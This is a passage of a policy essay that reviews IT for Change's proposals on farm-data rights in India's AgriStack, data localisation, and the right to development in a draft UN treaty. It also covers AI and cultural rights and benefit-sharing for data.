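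In *Designing an effective data-sharing framework for AgriStack*, Gurumurthy, Chami and Lakra (2025) argue for closing two legal gaps. The first is that India's 2023 data protection act does not cover some personal data that is already public, including many land records. A lender could combine these records to identify small farmers and charge them more. The second gap is in European law, which India might copy. The EU's Data Act recognises a farmer's claim to a machine's data only if she owns or leases the machine, so a farmer who pays a contractor to harvest her field has no claim to the yield data.

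They would instead treat farmers as "data originators", with rights over data from their land no matter who owns the sensor. Farmers could not waive these rights by contract. The table shows how the proposal would work for different kinds of data.

| Data | Who holds it | Who could use it | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public land and crop records | Government | Companies and researchers whose proposed use passes a check | Screening for discriminatory profiling, and consultation with farmers before reuse |
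| Data a farmer shares in return for a service | The company or agency providing the service | The provider, and others the farmer approves | Consent for each use; the farmer can see the data and take it to a competitor |
| Pooled data from many farms | Participants in the exchange | Holders of a permit | A limited purpose, a term of up to five years, public scrutiny and the return of improved data |
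| Companies' own data and inferences | Private companies | Public bodies, for needs such as responding to crop failure | Possible compulsory sharing, which they ask the government to consider |

Under a proposal by Gurumurthy and colleagues, an insurer that wanted a district's crop records to set its premiums would apply for a permit from a new regulator, the Agriculture Data Access Board. It would have to explain how it would avoid discriminating against small farmers, and farmers' organisations could help assess the application. If the insurer corrected or extended the records, it would have to return the improved version to the shared pool. The permit and the duty to give data back are borrowed from the EU's plans for health data. Without that duty, they argue, public data would subsidise private companies.

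They do not rely on consent for pooled data, because a farmer who refused would be no better protected than the 300 who turned down the supplier's sensors. The public would have a right to know and comment on how companies use the data.

The scheme could overwhelm farmers with requests, since it requires consent to each use, and India has well over 100 million farm holdings. Gurumurthy and colleagues suggest that farmers' organisations handle the requests, which would help where such organisations are strong. Attaching the rights to the farm also leaves open whether the landowner or the tenant exercises them, which matters because India has many informal tenancies. And a company that has to hand back every improvement may make fewer of them.

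The proposal controls who may use farm data and for what, but does not require the data to stay in India, so much of it could survive a trade agreement that banned localisation. The proposal could still conflict with a data-flow clause if a permit prevented a foreign company from sending the data home.

### Computing power and the New Deal

Part of Singh's argument is out of date. Software was a cheap import in 2017, but a country with excellent data may now have to rent the lower layers of the AI stack to use that data.

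This was a central concern at "Towards Regenerative AI", a conference of more than sixty participants that IT for Change held in Bengaluru in the autumn of 2025. Chami helped design the conference and served as a rapporteur. Shobhit S., Nayyar and Vaidya wrote up the discussions in *Towards Regenerative AI* without seeking consensus, so Chami may not hold every view in it. She is also one of several dozen co-creators of the statement that followed, IT for Change's *ReGenAI*, which calls for a "New Deal for the AI Economy" with four aims: dignified work, diversified economies, plural forms of knowledge and a flourishing planet.

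Shobhit S. and colleagues use "diversified economy" to mean one with many kinds of AI producer, including public institutions, small firms and cooperatives. They want countries to measure digital sovereignty by productive capacity, meaning what they can build and run themselves. Some "Indic" AI models fail this test because they run on American companies' clouds, even though their developers train them on Indian data and sell them under Indian brands.

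Participants suggested that governments buy AI from domestic suppliers where they can, pay for shared computing facilities, subsidise green data centres and give tax credits for open-source work. Global taxes on AI profits could finance public research. Participants also wanted public money for cooperatives and small firms, because venture capital favours companies that promise to grow very fast. Competition authorities should require data sharing and compatible systems before one company dominates a market. Rafael Zanatta of Data Privacy Brasil suggested limiting data transfers between a company's subsidiaries. This would make it harder, for instance, for a payments business to give its sister company's lenders an advantage.

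Few governments could afford all of this. Balaji Parthasarathy of the International Institute of Information Technology in Bangalore warned that industrial policy is focused on data centres and chip plants, which need a lot of capital and employ few people. Shared computing for universities and small firms looks like a better first purchase, because the same machines can be used for crop research one month and language tools the next.

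### The cost of restricting data

The usual objection to localisation is that it makes a country poorer. The European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank that favours free trade, estimated that an economy-wide requirement would cost India and Brazil 0.8% of GDP, Indonesia 0.7%, and South Korea and the EU 1.1%. India's loss would be about $21 billion a year, based on its 2017 GDP. IT for Change quotes these figures and replies with an argument from the researchers Shamel Azmeh and Christopher Foster that a country should also count what it gains if protected firms catch up with foreign ones.

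These models assume that restrictions make data services more expensive, then calculate the damage to industries that use them. UNCTAD notes that some rely on American figures for how much data each industry uses. It also cites a study of five African countries that found much smaller losses than in the EU, probably because those economies have fewer commercial links abroad, although unreliable electricity makes local data centres especially expensive. Another study in its review is more awkward for IT for Change. It found that data restrictions lower productivity, and that this result is driven by small and medium-sized firms, which IT for Change most wants to help.

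Most evidence on India concerns trade. ICRIER, an economic research institute in Delhi, studied India's trade with 37 partners from 2014 to 2018 and found that data flows increase it (ICRIER, 2019). But countries that trade heavily also have more reason to exchange data, so the finding is a poor guide to what India would lose from a particular restriction. Azmeh and Foster's reply is fair insofar as the models cannot predict the growth of companies that don't exist yet, but IT for Change offers no estimate of that growth either.

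It relies on China instead, and cites Alibaba and Tencent as proof that protection works. Data localisation does not explain their success very well, because China's broad requirement took effect with a cybersecurity law in 2017, and Alibaba had already listed in New York in 2014. Some sectors had earlier rules, but early funding and the blocking of foreign rivals probably mattered much more, as did a home market of more than a billion people, which Vietnam could not copy.

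India has an excellent public payments service and has kept its payment data in the country, but Indian-owned firms do not lead the market. In 2018 its central bank ordered companies to store Indian payment data only in India. The country also has a shared payments network, UPI, which any approved app can use and which has made instant payments free for hundreds of millions of people. Yet in 2025 two American-owned apps, Walmart's PhonePe and Google Pay, handled about four-fifths of UPI payments.

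Most developing countries have far smaller markets than India. A country of ten million people cannot support its own chip industry and would struggle to pay for a leading AI model. It can still keep good records of its crops and diseases, adapt an open-weight model to them and share a computing centre with its neighbours. The conference participants seem to accept this, since they asked for support that lets domestic firms take part in world markets and did not want to isolate those firms.

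### Domestic monopolies and state surveillance

Protecting domestic industry may just replace a foreign monopoly with a local one. Shobhit S. and colleagues report that participants at the conference raised this concern and gave examples of governments promoting domestic platforms with no gain in accountability. The Indian delivery riders whom Chami and her colleagues interviewed made much the same complaints as workers at Amazon. Requiring companies of every nationality to share data is better than favouring local owners, though local owners may be harder to regulate if they have connections in government.

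Surveillance is the more serious danger. When data has to stay in a country, that country's police and intelligence services can reach it more easily. The legal scholars Anupam Chander and Uyên Lê describe the worst case as "censorship + data localization = total control", in a paper that UNCTAD summarises. Another government may read data stored abroad, but a dissident usually has more to fear from her own government.

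Gurumurthy and Chami know that states abuse data, and they criticised China's social credit system in their 2020 essay. IT for Change counts privacy among its data rights and ranks no right above another. In the AgriStack brief, Gurumurthy and colleagues want every use of the data to meet the proportionality test that India's Supreme Court set in 2017. The test requires an intrusion on privacy to have a basis in law and go no further than its purpose requires. India's 2023 act nevertheless lets the central government exempt its own agencies. Gurumurthy and colleagues want a statute to establish the new farm-data board, but they do not say who would appoint its members or whether it could refuse a police request.

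## What would the right to development add to the governance of AI?

A national farm-data law cannot bind foreign governments and may not reach a company with no office in the country. Gurumurthy and Chami therefore also look to international human rights law, especially the right to development, which would give rich countries duties towards people in poorer ones.

### The right and the draft treaty

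The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on the Right to Development on 4 December 1986. It entitles "every human person and all peoples" to take part in, contribute to and enjoy economic, social, cultural and political development. A people can be a whole nation or a smaller community, such as an Indigenous group. Governments have duties under the Declaration rather than the right itself. They owe these duties chiefly to their own populations, but they must also cooperate with one another to remove obstacles to development.

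The duty to cooperate is the controversial part. A General Assembly declaration is only a recommendation, and no court can order a government to follow it. The United States voted against this one, and eight countries abstained, including Britain, West Germany and Japan. Western governments generally accept that a state should look after its own people's development, but deny that it legally owes other countries money or technology. Supporters answer that governments, including the United States, endorsed the right by consensus at a world conference in Vienna in 1993, though governments endorse many things at conferences that they would not put in a treaty.

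Developing countries have been trying to get a treaty on the right to development. Mussi (2026) lists four earlier UN declarations, on racial discrimination, discrimination against women, torture and children's rights, which all led to treaties, the slowest after 30 years. In July 2023 Zamir Akram, the Pakistani diplomat who chaired the UN working group on the right, submitted a final text, Akram (2023), *Draft international covenant on the right to development*. The experts who drafted it had disagreed about calling it a covenant. Akram chose the word to put the right on the same footing as the two main UN human rights treaties, the covenants of 1966, although the name makes no legal difference.

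Governments have not adopted the treaty. In November 2024, the General Assembly's human rights committee backed a resolution that took note of the draft, by 129 votes to 25 with 30 abstentions, according to Third World Network. In 2025, the chair of the UN's expert body on the right said that governments were negotiating the draft in New York, according to GCHRAGD's *Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025). In September 2026, China was still calling for progress on a treaty at a meeting to mark the declaration's fortieth anniversary, according to Zhang's *UN calls for renewed efforts to realize right to development* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same meeting that AI could improve lives but also drive exclusion.

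### What AI ethics leaves out

In "The Wicked Problem of AI Governance" (2019), Gurumurthy and Chami argue that AI policy needs more than ethics. By then companies and governments had published dozens of sets of ethical principles for AI, most of them about issues such as bias and privacy. Gurumurthy and Chami object that these principles do not change how economic power is distributed. The supplier with soil sensors on most of a district's farms, for example, could follow all of them and still drive its rival out of business.

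They distinguish two kinds of injustice, in terms familiar from the philosopher Nancy Fraser. Misrecognition means treating a group as inferior or invisible, as when voice software cannot understand speakers of a minority language. Maldistribution means dividing resources unfairly. If a company pays those speakers a small fee to record thousands of sentences and keeps all the profit from the improved software, it has reduced misrecognition but may have increased maldistribution.

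The standard they propose is "equality of autonomy", meaning that people have a comparable ability to decide how they live. A farmer who gets accurate advice but can buy only from the company that gives it has little autonomy. For countries, this standard is close to the right to development, which is a right to contribute to development as well as enjoy it. A country that imports excellent AI cheaply may enjoy the results without contributing much. Full equality between countries is unrealistic, though, since Ghana will never have as many options as the United States. A more practical aim would be for every country to have enough choice to refuse a bad offer.

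Gurumurthy and Chami, in their 2023 interview with Burch, proposed a worldwide agreement to protect basic human rights, with each country choosing its own path for AI above that minimum. One country might build public models, for instance, while its neighbour bought private ones, but neither could use them to persecute a minority. This is sensible for questions that one country can settle by itself, but less helpful when countries' choices conflict, such as when one wants to keep its data at home and another wants its companies to have access to it.

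### The comments on the treaty

IT for Change first commented on the draft in 2021, when it complained in its *Inputs to the Draft Convention on the Right to Development* that the world economy undermines poorer countries' "right to regulate". The duty to cooperate in Akram's final text covers technological problems and decent work, in line with IT for Change's earlier suggestions.

In May 2023, Gurumurthy, Chami, Amoha Sharma and Shreeja Sen proposed further changes, which IT for Change summarises in eleven points. The table compares the main ones with the text Akram submitted two months later.

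| Proposal | Duty it would create | Text of July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Name data extractivism as a concern (preamble) | None directly, but it would guide how governments read the rest | Absent; the preamble lists neo-colonisation and corruption as obstacles |
| Development sovereignty (Article 5) | Governments must leave other countries free to choose their economic policies | Phrase absent; Article 8 has a similar duty |
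| Digital rights (Article 6) | Governments must respect these rights in whatever they do for development | Absent; Article 6 lists civil, economic and other general rights |
| Virtual business (Article 11) | Governments must deal with rights abuses and tax evasion by companies that operate online | Absent; Article 11 covers conduct that is partly on a country's territory |
| Prior impact assessment (Article 11) | Governments must study the likely effects of their laws, including effects abroad, before acting | Article 21 requires assessments before and during a policy |
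| Data sovereignty (Article 13) | Donors must respect a country's control of its data when they provide training or other support | Absent; Article 13 supports better statistics |
| Benefit-sharing (Article 13) | International data rules must return part of the gain to the people the data came from | Absent; Article 4 has a general right to a fair distribution of benefits |

The specifically digital wording was dropped, but some of the omissions matter little. Suppose a company runs a lending app from California and has no staff in Kenya. Its conduct still takes place partly in Kenya, where the borrowers are, so Article 11 would require Kenya to protect them. The same article would require the United States, if it ratified the treaty, to regulate the company because it is American. Omitting digital rights also loses little, because privacy is already a civil right, and a right to the economic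 value of one's data, though new, would have been hard to apply without a definition.

Article 8 matters most for trade. Each government would promise not to impair, including through trade or investment, another's right to set its own development priorities. A developing country could cite this if a larger partner demanded that it give up data localisation in return for lower tariffs. But Article 8 only protects policies that are consistent with international law, which includes trade agreements. The clause would therefore be more useful to a country still negotiating a trade agreement than to one that has already signed.

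It is hard to credit the May 2023 comments with the parts that match them, because IT for Change was already quoting a right to regulate from an earlier draft in 2021, and the drafters may have planned the impact assessments without its help. The proposals that failed were the ones on data, its most distinctive contribution.

A month later Chami contributed to IT for Change's *Inputs for the 2023 Reports of the Special Rapporteur*, a response to the independent expert who reports to the UN on the right to development. It covers harm by multinational digital companies and calls for changes in trade, development finance, international tax and multistakeholder policymaking. Governments could make these reforms without a new treaty, and a country that collected more tax from platforms would have money to spend on development even if development were not recognized as a right.

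### AI and cultural rights

The UN's Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development then asked for evidence for a study of AI and cultural rights. IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice replied in December 2025 with their *Joint Submission to the Call for Input for EMRTD Study*. The document credits no individuals, so it is unclear whether Chami contributed to it.

IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice make an argument similar to the one from 2019. They complain that debate about AI and culture is mostly about authors' copyright and bias against minorities. They understand culture as a "living culture", which includes a people's freedom to choose its technology and keep producing its own knowledge. One of their examples is a taxi driver who has to follow an app's route, so her knowledge of the city no longer counts. This stretches cultural rights too far,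 because printed maps and street signs also made local knowledge less valuable. In their better example, a farming app can learn from farmers' knowledge of seeds and soil and then steer them towards its maker's products. If the app's advice turns out to be wrong a generation later, few people may remember the older practice.

They also describe how Kenya's culture department used AI-generated pictures of Maasai traditions that showed men wearing a neck bracelet traditionally worn only by women. A better model could correct the bracelet, but the Maasai would still have no say over the use of their image. Copyright would not help them much, because it usually protects an identifiable author for a limited time, whereas a traditional design belongs to a whole community and may be centuries old.

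IT for Change and its partner want national laws to protect Indigenous cultural expressions permanently. AI developers would have to publish summaries of their training data, as EU law requires. Communities whose data contributed significantly to a model would be entitled to free or preferential access to it and a share of the revenue. A "fair learning" exception could still allow training on copyrighted work, as long as the model's output did not seriously compete with the original creators.

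They want a commons for non-personal data and weaker trade-secret protection for datasets that matter to the public. These proposals are in tension with permanent community control. A dataset of local seed varieties could count as both a public resource and Indigenous knowledge, and a plant breeder would need to know whether to download it or ask permission. They propose separate rules for farming, health and other sectors, but do not say which principle takes priority when the two conflict.

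Others who responded to the UN put more weight on AI's potential. South Centre's *Input to the Expert Mechanism on the Right to Development* (2025) accepts that AI can advance human progress, but warns that unregulated use could worsen global disparities. According to CADE's *AI, cultural rights and development*, the Association for Progressive Communications and the digital rights group Derechos Digitales argue that AI can support or undermine cultural expression depending on its design and use, and they want AI policy to be feminist and culturally aware. IT for Change and its partner answered only the questions on risks and regulation, which makes their submission more useful on ownership but a poor guide to whether a community might gain from a translation tool or a digital archive.

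The expert body's chair, Klentiana Mahmutaj, drafted the study, and a panel discussed the draft in New York on 22 April 2026, according to Rutgers AI Ethics Lab's *Expert Panelist for UN Study on AI, Cultural Rights*. It is unclear how many of these proposals will be accepted in the final study.

### Would benefit-sharing work for data?

Benefit-sharing requires those who profit from a resource to return part of the gain to the people it came from. In May 2023, IT for Change proposed as a model the Nagoya Protocol, a 2010 agreement under the UN's biodiversity convention. Suppose a drug company wants to study a medicinal plant in a country that regulates access under the protocol. It first needs the government's consent, and often that of the Indigenous community that knows how to use the plant. The two sides then agree on terms, such as a fee, training for local scientists or a royalty on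 any drug. The company's home country has to check that the company got the required consent.

This works because the government controls something the company wants. Data is harder to control, since a company that trains a model on public web pages has usually copied them before anyone could refuse. The benefit is also harder to trace, because a drug may come from one plant, but a language model learns from billions of documents, and removing any one would make almost no difference. The analogy is much better for a dataset that a ministry still holds, such as hospital scans or crop records, because the ministry can set conditions before sharing it.

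Revenue sharing could also produce very little money. Suppose a company trains a model on 10 trillion words, 10 million of them in one small language, and earns $10 billion a year from the model. If the community that speaks the language received revenue in proportion to its words, it would get $10,000 a year, which is probably less than free access to the model would be worth.

The biodiversity convention has had a similar problem with gene sequences. Once a laboratory has published a plant's sequence, a company can download it without collecting the plant or asking for consent. In 2024 the convention's members agreed in Cali, Colombia, on a fund instead of tracing each sequence. Large companies in industries that use such data should pay 1% of their profits or 0.1% of their revenue into it, but the payments are voluntary. A compulsory fund would suit AI better than the Nagoya Protocol does,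 and would resemble the levy on technology companies that Chami requested at the UN in December 2025.

IT for Change and the Center for Global Digital Justice cite a treaty on seeds to show how badly voluntary sharing can go. The treaty gives breeders easier access to important crops. The two organizations report that seed companies have used this access but do not contribute to the treaty's benefit-sharing fund, and treat digital gene sequences as exempt. They propose enforceable rules on consent, origin and payment. Those rules would need the support of the countries where the companies are based.

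### Objections

Judges can apply parts of the right to development, although critics often call it too vague to enforce. A court would struggle to decide how much development a person is entitled to, or which government failed to provide it. But the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights makes the right binding on nearly every country in Africa, and the commission that oversees the charter found in the Endorois case that Kenya had violated this right. Kenya had evicted the Endorois, a herding community, from land around Lake Bogoria to make a game reserve, without properly consulting them or giving them a fair share of the benefits. The commission recommended returning the land and paying royalties, but Kenya has been slow to comply.

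IT for Change also wants consultation and a share of the benefits when it comes to data, so the case is encouraging. But it was much simpler, involving one community, one piece of land and the community's own government. To show that an American company's model had held back Kenya's development, a lawyer would have to separate the model's effect from the effects of bad schools, debt and everything else.

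Western opposition is a bigger obstacle to the treaty. CETIM, a Geneva organisation that supports the treaty, reports that at the negotiations in May 2023 the EU and Britain opposed a convention and wanted governments to concentrate on the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's targets for 2030. CETIM replies that the world is going to miss those targets, which is a fair criticism of the goals but does not show that a treaty would have met them. If the United States stayed out, it would have no duty under the treaty to regulate the companies that Gurumurthy and Chami most want to restrain. Developing countries could still use the treaty among themselves, for instance to agree on common conditions for access to their health data.

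Governments might also use the right against their own citizens, by claiming that development requires censorship or surveillance. ISHR, a group that supports human rights defenders, insists in its *Submission on the second revised text of the draft convention* (2023) that nobody should use the right to justify limiting other rights. The danger is real in Myanmar, where the military has used AI to silence dissent since the coup of 2021, according to Human Rights Myanmar's *Impact of AI and the digital dictatorship on cultural life in Myanmar* (2025). On paper, Article 3 of Akram's text prevents such abuse by forbidding governments from promoting one human right by denying another. Gurumurthy, Chami, Sharma and Sen also wanted development to conform to digital rights. But they asked for countries to have sovereignty over "the data resources of their citizens" too, which in a dictatorship would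 give the regime control of that data.

Finally, existing rights may be enough. The 1966 covenants protect privacy, culture and the benefits of science, and both begin with the right of peoples to pursue their own development. Existing rights are also easier to build on politically, because the right to development still divides governments. On 6 October 2026 the UN Human Rights Council adopted its first resolution on AI and human rights without a vote, according to the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law*.

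Most existing rights protect individuals against their own government. Gurumurthy and Chami imagine a drug company that uses a government's health records to predict epidemics, then rents the predictions back to that government. The company could do this without violating any patient's privacy or refusing anyone treatment, so individual rights give the country little basis for demanding a share of the benefits. A collective right to a fair distribution of benefits would provide that basis. The health ministry could also secure a share by requiring free predictions in the contract when it released the records. The right to development would add most where nobody signed a contract, as with text copied from the web, or where a poor country had too little bargaining power to insist on good terms.
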